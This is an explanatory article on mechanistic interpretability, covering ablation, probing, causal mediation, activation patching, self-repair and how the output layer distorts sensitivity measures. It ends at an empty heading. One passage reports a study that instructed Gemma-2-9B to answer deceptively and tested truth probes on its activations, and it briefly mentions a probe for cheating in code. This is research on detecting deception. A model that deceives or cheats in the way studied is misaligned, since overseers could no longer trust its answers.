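# Telling reliance from fragility when a model's output is sensitive to an internal feature

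## What it means for a model to use an internal feature

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network computes its output by examining the numbers inside it. In a common experiment, a researcher picks an internal quantity that seems to represent some property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural or whether a statement is true, changes that quantity while the network runs, and watches the output. If the output changes, researchers usually conclude that the network uses the quantity. They may be right, but the output may also have changed because almost any change to that part of the network would affect it, because the network was already close to a different answer on that input, or because the experiment put the network into a state that no real input produces.

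### Activations, features and outputs

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position the network computes a vector of numbers, the activation. Much of the research concerns the residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer $\ell$, leaving out normalisation, as

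$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where the attention term moves information between token positions, $h'_\ell$ is the stream after that term has gone in, and the MLP term transforms each position on its own. Because layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, a vector that a researcher inserts at one layer travels on to the later ones unless something cancels it.

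A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes in its activations, often as a direction, so that the activation lies further along some vector $v$ when more of the property is present. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, use the word for the property itself, while Barez and colleagues use it for the geometric structure that carries the property and require that structure to be causally relevant to the model's behaviour. Under this requirement, every feature is used by definition, so a definition without this requirement is more useful for asking whether a network uses a given feature.

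A feature's share of the variation in a model's activations is a poor guide to its role in the model's output. Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks to report two properties of a string of binary digits. The easy property was the value of a single digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and each property determined exactly one output, yet the easy one accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer.

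The network turns its final activation into a score, or logit, $z_i$ for every possible next token. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the loss is $-\log p$ of the correct token. Many experiments measure the margin, which is the difference between the logits of two competing answers. Output sensitivity is how much the chosen measure changes when a researcher changes an activation, and it can be quite different for logits, probabilities and loss.

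### Interventions

An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation while the rest of the network runs as usual. Every intervention is equivalent to adding a vector, the perturbation $\delta$, to the activation $h(x)$ that the network computed for input $x$. The common types differ in how $\delta$ is chosen.

- Zero ablation wipes the activation out: $\delta = -h(x)$.
- Mean ablation puts an average over some set of inputs in its place: $\delta = \bar{h} - h(x)$.
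- Resample ablation substitutes the activation from another input, drawn at random: $\delta = h(x') - h(x)$.
- Added noise makes $\delta$ a random draw, usually Gaussian. Some information about $x$ survives.
- Activation patching has the same formula as resample ablation, but the researcher usually picks $x'$ to differ from $x$ in one respect, for instance a plural subject where $x$ has a singular one.
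- Steering adds a fixed direction at a chosen strength: $\delta = \alpha v$.

Any of these can act on the whole activation or only on its component along one direction. For a unit vector $v$, zeroing only that component means $\delta = -(v \cdot h)\,v$, which doesn't change anything orthogonal to $v$.

Ablating a feature means replacing its value with another, and no replacement is neutral. Zero is an arbitrary value for the model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, and an average may match no activation the network ever computes. The result can also depend on the output measure and on which inputs supply the reference values, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes, drawing on earlier work.

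### Decoding a feature and changing the output

To find out whether an activation contains a feature, researchers train a probe, a small and usually linear classifier that predicts the feature from the activation. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the feature is decodable, meaning it correlates with the activation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe that predicts from some layer whether a chat model will refuse a request. The layer may still have no part in the refusal, because an earlier layer encodes something else that affects both that layer and the refusal.

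Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much what can be decoded from a model's activations can differ from what affects its behaviour. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, to answer deceptively when judging factual statements "True" or "False". A truth probe at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then split the activation with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked these directions by alignment with the probe's weights, and again by the gradient of the True/False margin, which is how steeply the margin responds to a small change in each direction's weight. The top 100 directions in each ranking had 12 in common, and the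 rank correlation was 0.10.

Next they removed sets of 16 directions and counted how often the answer flipped. The shift column gives the relative change in the probe's score.

| Directions removed | Answers flipped | Probe shift |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest by gradient alone | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Chosen by alignment and strength of activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
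| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the directions most aligned with the probe shifted the probe's output three times as far as removing the shared set did, but flipped half as many answers. The size of the removal does not explain why fewer answers flipped, since it took out 13.9% of the activation's norm, compared with 5.7% for the shared set.

The signal the probe found did affect the model's answers. Removing its whole direction flipped 18.1% of them, and removing the set chosen by alignment and activation strength together flipped nearly as many. The probe's weights alone, however, were a poor guide to importance. The comparison also favored the shared set, because the gradient ranking selects for influence on the output, though that ranking did poorly by itself. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked directions on half the statements and tested on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2%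 against 8.5%. These results come from one model and one layer. Tiwari and colleagues also tried the method on a probe for cheating in code, but there the autoencoder preserved only 26% of the probe's signal, and removing the directions the method found barely affected the original probe.

An intervention that flips answers supports a stronger claim than a probe does. Still, in the refusal example, Joshi and colleagues would let a researcher conclude only that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested, not that the layer is the refusal mechanism. A steering vector may mix several concepts, or change the output through a pathway that the model's own computation never uses. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them.

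The Gemma experiment shows why this caution is needed. Across 800 statements, removing the shared set of directions changed the answer from "True" to "False" 86 times and from "False" to "True" only 4 times. Tiwari and colleagues take this imbalance as a sign that the directions carry evidence for "True". They may be right, but the model originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so the removal flipped 12% of its "True" answers and 4% of its "False" answers, a much milder contrast than 86 to 4. Directions that only made the model favor one answer, regardless of the statement, would produce a similar pattern.

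A small effect is just as hard to interpret. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) removed the direction a probe had found and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. The information was still present elsewhere in the activation, so an unchanged output could not show that the model did not need it.

### Reliance and fragility

A model relies on a feature when natural variation in the feature changes the output through the model's normal computation, in the way the feature's content implies. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* gives an example. The language model BERT has to fill the gap in "The man with the children [MASK] at us", and prefers "waves" to "wave". If BERT relies on the number of the subject, then giving it the activation of a plural subject should make "wave" more likely and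 "waves" less likely. A jump in the probability of "banana" would also be an effect, but one unrelated to number.

Harding proposes testing for use by reducing the information that the activation carries about the property, leaving the activation otherwise unchanged, and checking whether the output gets worse. If the information about grammatical number is removed, BERT should give the singular and plural verb forms about equal probability. It is hard to leave the rest of the activation unchanged. The same vector may also carry the grammatical structure of the sentence, and an intervention that damages this structure along with number will make the output worse for a reason other than the loss of number.

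The condition about content is just as hard to meet. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, observe that showing a state has some causal role does not show that the system uses it in the way its supposed content would entail. Their example is the frog's optic tectum, a midbrain region that responds to small moving dark spots and drives the snap at prey. Biologists have known about this role for decades and still argue about what the region represents. Causal mediation analysis measures part of the "normal computation" in the definition with the natural indirect effect, the share of an input change's effect on the output that passes through one chosen component.

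Sensitivity indicates fragility rather than reliance when the output changes regardless of the perturbation's content, or changes only in internal states that natural inputs do not produce. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) make a related distinction between two ways an ablation can harm a model. Deletion removes information that later layers needed, while spoofing inserts information that was not there. The inserted value may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with everything else the model has computed and make later activations incoherent.

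Li and Janson estimated how much of the damage from ablation is spoofing by searching for the constant replacement value that does the least damage. Zero, the mean, a randomly drawn activation and this best constant are all independent of the input, so they delete the same information, and any extra damage must come from what they insert. The test sentences described one named person giving something to another, and GPT-2 small, an early language model, had to supply the recipient's name. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% of the damage of zero ablation, 17.7% of that of resample ablation and 33.0% of that of mean ablation, so most of the damage these standard methods measured was spoofing.

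If a researcher inserts a value for a feature and the model answers as if the input had been different, the model is behaving as we would expect if it relied on that feature. Spoofing counts as fragility only when it makes the model's output incoherent.

Reliance and fragility can both be true of the same feature. Suppose a model chooses verbs by the number of the subject, and in some sentence it gives "waves" only a slightly higher probability than "wave". Switching the number flips the verb, but adding a random vector of the same length might flip it too. A researcher might also steer so far along the number direction that the model produces gibberish, which isn't evidence that the model relies on number, even though it does. An experiment has to determine whether reliance or fragility produced the measured change, and the two explanations differ on four predictions.

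1. Under reliance the output moves in the direction the content implies. Plural in place of singular favours plural verbs, and the opposite swap favours singular ones. Under fragility the movement has no particular tie to the content, and opposite perturbations may do the same damage.

2. If the model relies on the feature, the real change does more than an equally large unrelated one. The comparison calls for a size-matched null, a control perturbation with the same norm and entry point as the real one but unrelated content. A merely fragile site responds to both about equally.

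3. The effect of a feature the model relies on appears within the natural range of activations. Exchanging the values that the network itself computes for singular and plural subjects should be enough. A fragile effect may show up only several times beyond that range, or in some other off-distribution activation, meaning one unlike any that natural inputs produce.

4. Reliance persists on inputs the model handles well, where it answers correctly and by a comfortable margin. The answer itself need not flip there, but the margin should still shift the right way. An effect that comes from fragility may fade on such inputs and gather on those where the model is wrong or nearly undecided.

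## Causal mediation and what an indirect effect establishes

Causal mediation analysis, a set of methods from statistics and epidemiology, divides the effect of a cause among the routes it takes. Interpretability researchers use one of its quantities, the natural indirect effect, to test the route condition in the definition of reliance. They usually compute it with activation patching.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

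Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses the example of a drug that gives patients a headache. Patients take aspirin for the headache, and aspirin has its own effect on the disease, so the drug affects recovery both directly and through aspirin. An investigator can isolate the direct effect by holding aspirin intake constant. The effect through aspirin is harder to isolate, because holding a variable constant can't switch off the direct effect. Pearl's solution was to withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken if they were on the drug, so that any change in recovery comes from the aspirin.

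In a network, the input takes the place of the drug and a component's activation takes the place of the aspirin. Let $M(x)$ be the activation that the component computes on input $x$, and let $Y(x, m)$ be the output measure when the network runs on $x$ with the component set to $m$. Changing the input from $x$ to $x'$ has a total effect (TE), a natural direct effect (NDE) and a natural indirect effect (NIE):

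$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{TE}(x \to x') &= Y(x', M(x')) - Y(x, M(x)) \\
\mathrm{NDE}(x \to x') &= Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x, M(x)) \\
\mathrm{NIE}(x \to x') &= Y(x, M(x')) - Y(x, M(x))
\end{aligned}$$

For the direct effect, the input changes and the component keeps its old value. For the indirect effect, the input stays the same and the component takes the value it would have had on the new input. Pearl averages all three effects over a population. In a "natural" effect, the mediator takes a value it would have had on its own, whereas in a "controlled" effect the investigator sets the value, such as two tablets for everybody.

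The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. This patient's natural direct effect is zero, since the drug without aspirin does nothing. Suppose that aspirin without the drug does nothing either. Then the indirect effect is also zero, although the patient recovers under treatment and the recovery depends entirely on the aspirin. What does always hold is

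$$\mathrm{TE}(x \to x') = \mathrm{NIE}(x \to x') - \mathrm{NDE}(x' \to x),$$

where the last term is the direct effect of the opposite change of input. In a linear system, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effect, and the formula turns into the familiar sum. Transformers are not linear.

### Activation patching as an indirect effect

Medical researchers need strong assumptions to estimate an indirect effect because they can't both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated. But a network can run on the same input any number of times, with any component set to any value. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) made this point in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, which introduced mediation analysis to language models to study gender bias.

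Vig and colleagues' running example is the prompt "The nurse said that". The model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio is 13.1. They express effects as relative changes, so the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To find the indirect effect through one neuron, they leave "nurse" in the prompt and set that neuron to the value it had with "man". This is activation patching, so for one pair of inputs, one component and one output measure, the patching score equals the indirect effect exactly, with no sampling error. An average over many pairs is less certain because Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that exact scores vary widely from input to input.

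In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues applied causal mediation analysis to subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 and two other models. They switched the subject of a sentence between singular and plural, then patched single neurons and measured how the model's preference between the two verb forms changed. When the verb directly followed the subject, the indirect effects in GPT-2 rose steadily towards the last layers. When even one adverb separated them, the effects peaked at layer 0 and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to nothing at the end of the network. In a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the indirect effects stayed close to zero beyond layer 0, so the pattern came from training, not the architecture.

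The choice of output measure affects how large such effects look. The ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits, so relative effects grow exponentially as that difference shifts. For adjacent subjects and verbs, Finlayson and colleagues report average total effects between 1,000 and 5,000. On a single prompt, effects of that size would correspond to a shift of about 7 to 8.5 in the logit margin. An average of ratios also depends heavily on the few prompts with the largest shifts. Margins are easier to use in an example because a shift of 4 counts as 4 on any prompt.

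### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model continues "The keys on the table" or "The key on the table", and the output measure is the margin for "are" over "is". A researcher copies the activation at one layer and position from the singular run into the plural run. In a separate run, the researcher instead adds random noise there, with the same norm as the change from the patch.

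| Input | Activation at the chosen site | Margin for "are" |
|---|---|---|
| Plural | Its own | +3 |
| Singular | Its own | −2 |
| Plural | From the singular run | −1 |
| Plural | Its own plus noise | +1 |

The total effect of changing the subject from plural to singular is −2 − 3 = −5. The indirect effect through the site is −1 − 3 = −4. The noise has an effect of −2.

Both interventions lowered the margin, but only the patch reversed the answer. As in Harding's test on BERT, an intervention that only destroys the information about number should move the margin towards its value for a subject of unknown number, which is about zero if the model has no default. A drop from +3 to +1 under noise is consistent with this loss of information, but also with many other kinds of damage. The patch brought the margin down to −1, so the singular activation must have added something that favours "is".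 A reversal that the researcher predicted from the feature's content is therefore much better evidence of reliance than a weakening of the original answer.

The argument is weaker when there are only two possible answers. Because the measure compares only "is" and "are", any intervention that makes the model abandon "are" counts as a switch to "is". If damage made the model choose between the two verbs at random, half of the damaged runs would give the predicted answer, compared with only about one in ten in a task with ten equally likely alternatives to the original answer. Researchers who can choose the task should prefer one with many possible answers. Whatever the task, they should also check the full output distribution, where a jump in the probability of an irrelevant word would reveal the damage.

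A default answer makes accidental reversals even more likely, but only towards the default. Finlayson and colleagues found that GPT-2 prefers the correct verb more strongly after plural subjects than after singular ones in every sentence structure they tried, and they suggest that the model may treat plural verb forms as the default. If so, destroying the number information in a singular sentence could produce "are" without any plural information. The change in the example, from "are" to "is", would go against such a default, so it is less likely to happen by accident. In the Gemma experiment, removing directions changed "True" to "False" far more often than the reverse, and it was just as hard to tell whether this was a shift towards "False" or a loss of evidence.

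The remedy is to patch in both directions. Suppose that copying the plural activation into the singular run gives a margin of +1. The model now answers "are" to a singular subject, and no single default can explain both reversals. The reverse patch also shows why it is unwise to read −4 out of −5 as "80% of the effect passes through this site". The direct effect of changing plural to singular is the margin under the reverse patch minus the original plural margin, 1 − 3 = −2. By the same calculation, that would be another 40% of the effect, bringing the total to 120%.

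### Interchange interventions

The agreement example tests a hypothesis about one pair of sentences. An interchange intervention applies the same operation systematically and compares the results with an explicit model of what the network is supposed to compute. The researcher writes down a small causal model of the task. For agreement it might have one intermediate variable, the number of the subject, which determines the verb. The researcher then picks a base input and a source input, runs the network on the base, and sets the chosen site to the value it takes on the source. The same exchange in the causal model gives the predicted output. In the notation of *PLOT* (2026), a paper on finding the right sites, the network's side of the comparison is

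$$\mathfrak{N}\big(x^b;\ \mathrm{do}(s \leftarrow s(x^s))\big),$$

the output on base $x^b$ with site $s$ set to its value on source $x^s$.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of base and source pairs on which the network's output agrees with the causal model's prediction. A network can get every ordinary input right and still score below 100%. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) includes a tiny network that is correct on all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs. The causal model has two intermediate variables, and each allows sixteen ordered pairs of base and source, which makes 32 exchanges. The network's output differed from the causal model's prediction on six of them, for an accuracy of 81.25%, so the causal model did not fully describe how the network reached its answers.

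How much an accuracy score shows depends on which pairs it includes. In the agreement task, if the subjects are both singular or both plural in half the pairs, the causal model predicts no change for half the exchanges. An intervention at a site with no influence would then score 50%. Only pairs where the predicted answer differs from the base answer test the site's contribution, but in two-answer tasks, an accidental reversal also counts as a success on these pairs.

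A feature may be spread across several neurons or components. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore defines a distributed version, in which the researcher rotates the activation into a new set of axes, exchanges only some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates back. Researchers usually find the rotation by training it to raise the same accuracy score as before, and this training can overfit. For this reason, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) returns to plain activation patching, which involves no training, and criticises earlier work on syntax for not checking that trained alignments hold up on new kinds of sentence.

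### What an indirect effect leaves open

An indirect effect is the combined effect of everything the researcher changed in the activation. The activations for "The key on the table" and "The keys on the table" differ in the number of the subject, but they also differ in which word the model read and in whatever the model associates with each word. The site might carry "the last noun was singular", which gives the same verbs in simple sentences. Sentences such as "The key to the cabinets" can distinguish this property from the number of the subject, because the subject and the nearest noun differ in number. Taking the source activation from a sentence with a different noun controls for the word itself. Each such control rules out one alternative explanation, but the indirect effect could still be due to a property that nobody considered.

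The patched state may also be unnatural even though each part of it is natural. One site holds an activation from a singular sentence while everything else that has processed the subject still holds plural values, a combination that no ordinary sentence produces. How later layers resolve this conflict may be weak evidence of how they behave without one, which is the incoherent kind of spoofing that Li and Janson describe. The patch may instead work through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

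It is also unclear whether the effect would be the same if the rest of the network were in another state. In the worked example the site was worth 4 when the rest of the model was processing a plural sentence and 3 when it was processing a singular one. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the difference the interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it. Writing $a$ for the clean input and $a'$ for the altered one, they define it as

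$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a'),$$

which for the example is 3 − 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. Terminology differs here. Vaidyanathan and colleagues reserve "natural indirect effect" for putting the altered activation into the clean run, and call the opposite patch the "pure indirect effect", whereas in Pearl's definition either one is a natural indirect effect with its own starting point. Whatever the names, the sizes of the two differ by exactly INT.

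They prove that

$$|\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max\|\nabla^2\Psi\|,$$

where $\delta_M$ is how far the change of input moves the component's output, $\delta_B$ is how far it moves the output of the bypass, and the last factor measures how sharply the rest of the network, $\Psi$, curves between the states involved. Similar inputs keep the first two factors small. On agreement prompts, which differ in one word, ranking the components of GPT-2 small by one kind of patch gave almost the same order as ranking them by the other, with a rank correlation of 0.996. It fell to 0.509 on the task of supplying a recipient's name when the altered prompts used names that never repeat, and in GPT-2 medium to 0.15. This also accounts for a result that surprised Vig and colleagues, who found that direct and indirect effects on gender bias nearly added up to the total. In the part of that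 work where Vaidyanathan and colleagues trace the near-additivity, the inputs differed only in "she" versus "he".

A related gap opens when researchers assemble separate patching results into a circuit, a diagram of components and the connections between them. Suppose that component A feeds component B. Patching A lets B recompute, and patching B leaves A as it was. Neither experiment puts B in a state that doesn't follow from A's while A is also changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out what this hides. Let one number $a$ summarise A's output, with original value $a_0$, let $b$ summarise B's, and let B recompute to $ma + c$. Take any hypothesis about how the output depends on $a$ and $b$, and add the term

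$$\lambda\,(a - a_0)(b - ma - c).$$

The first bracket is zero whenever the researcher patches only B, and the second is zero whenever the researcher patches only A. The new hypothesis therefore fits every result from patching a single component as well as the old one did, however large $\lambda$ is. The two hypotheses predict different results when A and B change together.

The missing runs are easy to do, and the problem was small in the one circuit where Kadu and colleagues did them. In the recipient's-name circuit of GPT-2 small, certain attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) copy the right name to the output, and earlier heads steer them away from the wrong one. Kadu and colleagues changed an earlier head and measured whether a name-copying head, with its output held fixed, still had the same effect. In the median run the effect changed by 2.62% of its typical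 size, and a preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts met its criteria in all eight sentence templates. They call the result exploratory, partly because a comparison with control heads was inconclusive. The result is compatible with the much larger interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found in the same circuit, since those come from changing the input to the whole rest of the network rather than changing one upstream head.

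### Change in an activation and change in the output

Patching every component is slow, so it would be convenient to look instead for the activations that change most when the input changes. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, tested whether the two methods agree. They corrupted math problems and other questions with typos, scanning errors and similar noise, then measured sensitivity and patching recovery at each layer. They use "sensitivity" to mean how far the corruption moved the layer's activation, computed as one minus the cosine similarity between the clean and corrupted activations, which is different from the sensitivity of the output. To measure patching recovery, they put the clean activation into the corrupted run and counted how many of the failed questions the model then got right.

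As a check on the method, they also patched all layers at once, which ought to restore nearly every answer. Two models passed their 80% threshold, Phi-3.5 with 100% and Llama-3-8B with 90%. In both, patching tended to help least at the layers the corruption changed most, with rank correlations across layers between −0.72 and −0.88. In Llama-3, the corruption changed activations more at deeper layers, while patching worked best at layer 1 and stayed above baseline only through layer 8.

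These correlations rest on very little data. Neighbouring layers behave alike, and Labiosa and colleagues estimate that after allowing for this each correlation has an effective sample size of only 3 to 5. They report p-values below 0.001, but even five independent layers in perfectly reversed order would give a two-sided p-value of about 0.017. For Llama-3, a strong negative correlation would appear if one quantity rose with depth and the other fell, whatever the reason for either trend. Gemma-2-9B had a positive correlation of 0.39, but its patching results are less reliable because patching every layer restored only 60% of its answers. The study is good evidence that the size of an internal change can be a bad guide to its effect on the output, but it does not establish that the two are opposed in general.

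Even patching recovery did not show where to repair the models. When the researchers trained small add-on modules to correct the corrupted inputs, modules in the early and middle layers generally made the models worse, and only those in the deepest layers did no harm. Patching correctly showed where supplying the exact clean activation for one question helps, but a trained module has to apply a single learned correction to all questions, including uncorrupted ones.

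### Why a small effect does not rule out reliance

A small indirect effect needs to be interpreted at least as carefully as a large one. Pearl's patient example shows that an indirect effect can be zero even when the outcome depends entirely on the mediator. In networks, the most common reason for a misleadingly small effect is redundancy, where several components carry the same information and any one of them is enough.

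Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves a theorem that separates what patching measures from what ablation measures. In the idealised network of the theorem, each component $i$ adds $\beta_i \alpha_i(x)$ to a score whose sign decides the answer. The number $\alpha_i(x)$ is how active the component is on input $x$, and $\beta_i$ is how strongly it affects the score. Patching component $i$ from input $x_A$ into the run on $x_B$ changes the score by

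$$\beta_i\,[\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)],$$

while ablating it in the run on $x_B$ changes the score by

$$-\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B).$$

The effect of patching a component depends on how its activation differs between the two inputs, while the effect of ablating it depends on its activation at one of them. Neither effect limits how large or small the other can be.

An example with three components, built to Khemais's recipe, shows how much the results of patching and ablation can differ. Each component contributes −0.5 on $x_B$ and +1 on $x_A$, and a constant adds 0.5, so the scores are −1 and +3.5. Patching any one component into the run on $x_B$ raises the score from −1 to +0.5 and flips the answer. Ablating any one raises the score only to −0.5, which doesn't change the answer. A researcher would conclude from patching that each component is enough to determine the answer, but from single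 ablations that none of them matters. Only ablating all three together, which raises the score to +0.5 and flips the answer, shows that the answer depended on them.

Something similar happened in a small transformer that Khemais trained to look up values in a list of key-value pairs, where a marker indicated whether to translate the key first. Patching the output of the first MLP layer changed the answer in 85% of 20 test pairs. Ablating that output still left 57% of answers correct on the inputs that needed translation. The theorem assumes that components add up and that removing one leaves the others unchanged, which is only approximately true in real networks.

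In language models, the other components often do change in ways that hide the damage. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated single attention layers while a model recalled facts and found that another attention layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would be an obvious reason for a model to learn backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the same tendency, called self-repair, for individual attention heads in Pythia-1B across a million tokens of its training data. Without self-repair, removing a head should lower the correct token's logit by about as much as the head directly contributes to it. The drop was smaller for many heads, including some in the last layer, which have no later attention or MLP layers to compensate for them.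 The repair was usually incomplete, so ablating such a head tends to understate its contribution but not hide it completely.

The recipient's-name circuit contains some well-studied backup heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found one whose removal lowers the margin for the correct name by only 0.05 in the intact model. After they ablated the main name-copying heads, removing it lowered the margin by 0.31. Another head changed from lowering the margin by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. A researcher who only corrupted heads in a clean run would have badly underestimated one of the main heads. Corrupting it lowered the margin by just 0.29, which ranked it twelfth, but restoring its clean activation in a corrupted run raised the margin by 2.58, more than for any other head.

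The natural response is to ablate everything that might carry the information. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (Han and Kim, 2026) shows how much that changes the conclusion. Its networks take a 32-frame ultrasound clip of a heart and estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. To test whether a network uses the ventricle, Han and Kim replaced that part of the image with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan and compared the change in the estimate with the change from replacing an equal area somewhere else. They ablated the input rather than an activation, but the logic is the same.

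Han and Kim tested a video transformer by first ablating the ventricle in only the two frames where experts had outlined it. The model's estimate moved by 0.0173, compared with 0.0182 when they ablated a control area, a ratio of 0.95. That result alone would suggest that the network ignores the ventricle. When they ablated the same region in all 32 frames, the ratio rose to 2.0. The other 30 frames had supplied the information that the first ablation removed. Measurement noise is an unlikely explanation, because two independent batches of replacements gave a reliability between 0.90 and 0.98 across the ablation conditions.

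The equal-area control is essential here because a larger ablation also does more unspecific damage. The MambaVision study of block ablation used size-matched nulls for the same reason. In 95% of cases with two frames ablated, the transformer's estimate responded neither to the loss of the ventricle nor to the loss of the region that an attribution map had marked as important. With all frames ablated, the figure was still 62%. In some of those remaining cases the network may not use the ventricle, and in others it may still get the same information from parts of the image that the ablation left intact.

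## Why sensitivity is higher where the model is wrong or unsure

Intervening on a feature often changes a model's output most on inputs where the model is wrong or undecided. The model may rely on the feature more heavily in those cases, but the same pattern appears when the feature contributes exactly the same amount on every input, because of how the network turns scores into probabilities and a loss. The pattern also appears when the network's internal computation is less stable on inputs it learned poorly. Sometimes the feature does cause the mistakes, and correcting for input difficulty would then hide its effect.

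### How the output layer distorts a constant effect

Let $h$ be the final activation and let $W$ be the matrix that turns it into logits, $z = Wh$, with one row $w_i$ for each possible answer. If the correct answer is $y$, the loss is $L = -\log p_y$. Its derivative with respect to the logit $z_i$ is $p_i$ for a wrong answer and $p_y - 1$ for the correct one. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_h L = W^\top (p - e_y),$$

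where $e_y$ is the one-hot label, a vector with 1 at the correct answer and 0 everywhere else. When the model is confidently right, $p$ is almost equal to $e_y$ and the gradient almost vanishes, so a small change to $h$ barely affects the loss, whatever the change represents. When the model is confident in a wrong answer $j$, the gradient is close to $w_j - w_y$, and any movement along that difference counts in full.

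The same factor appears at every earlier layer. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to an earlier activation, the gradient there is $J^\top(p - e_y)$.

With only two possible answers, everything depends on the margin $m$ of the correct answer over the wrong one. The probability of the correct answer is $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and

$$\frac{dL}{dm} = -(1-p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dm} = p(1-p).$$

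The sensitivity of the loss, $1-p$, rises from 0 to 1 as the model goes from confidently right to confidently wrong. The sensitivity of the probability peaks at 0.25 when the model is undecided and falls on both sides. It is 0.018 at margins of both 4 and −4, so by this measure a confident error is as insensitive as a confident correct answer.

Suppose removing a feature lowers the margin by one unit on every input. The model is confidently right on input A, barely right on B and confidently wrong on C.

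| Input | Margin | Rise in loss | Loss after ÷ loss before | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 to 3 | 0.03 | 2.68 | 0.029 |
| B | 0.5 to −0.5 | 0.50 | 2.05 | 0.245 |
| C | −4 to −5 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 0.011 |

The rise in loss makes the model seem to rely on the feature 16 times as much on B as on A, and twice as much on C as on B. The ratio of losses gives the opposite order, with A highest and C lowest. The fall in probability is largest on B and smallest on C, and a count of flipped answers would show an effect only on B. The rise in loss correctly measures how much harm the removal does, but here it doesn't measure how much the feature contributes to the decision, because that contribution is the same on all three inputs.

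Comparing the whole output distribution doesn't avoid the problem. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes that the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, has the advantage of never being negative, whereas a logit difference can move either way. But for two answers and a small shift $\Delta$ in the margin, the KL divergence is about $\tfrac{1}{2}p(1-p)\Delta^2$, so it contains the same factor $p(1-p)$ as the change in probability. The divergence is 0.012 for input A, 0.122 for B and 0.007 for C.

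Random noise that raises the margin as often as it lowers it, with standard deviation $s$, increases the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}s^2 p(1-p)$ on average, which is largest where the model is undecided. An intervention that always pushes against the correct answer increases the loss most where the model is confidently wrong. Comparing their effects on the loss therefore gives results that depend on which inputs the researcher chose, even if each has the same effect on the margin for every input.

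Models that predict quantities have a similar problem. With squared error, if the prediction is off by $e$ and an intervention shifts it by $d$, the loss changes by $2ed + d^2$, where the first term is proportional to the existing error. *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (2026) scores interventions by how much they raise the loss during particular events in a simulated physical scene, such as a collision or a period when an object is hidden. If a model already predicts one kind of event worse than another, the rises in loss for the two are not directly comparable.

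### Ratios of losses

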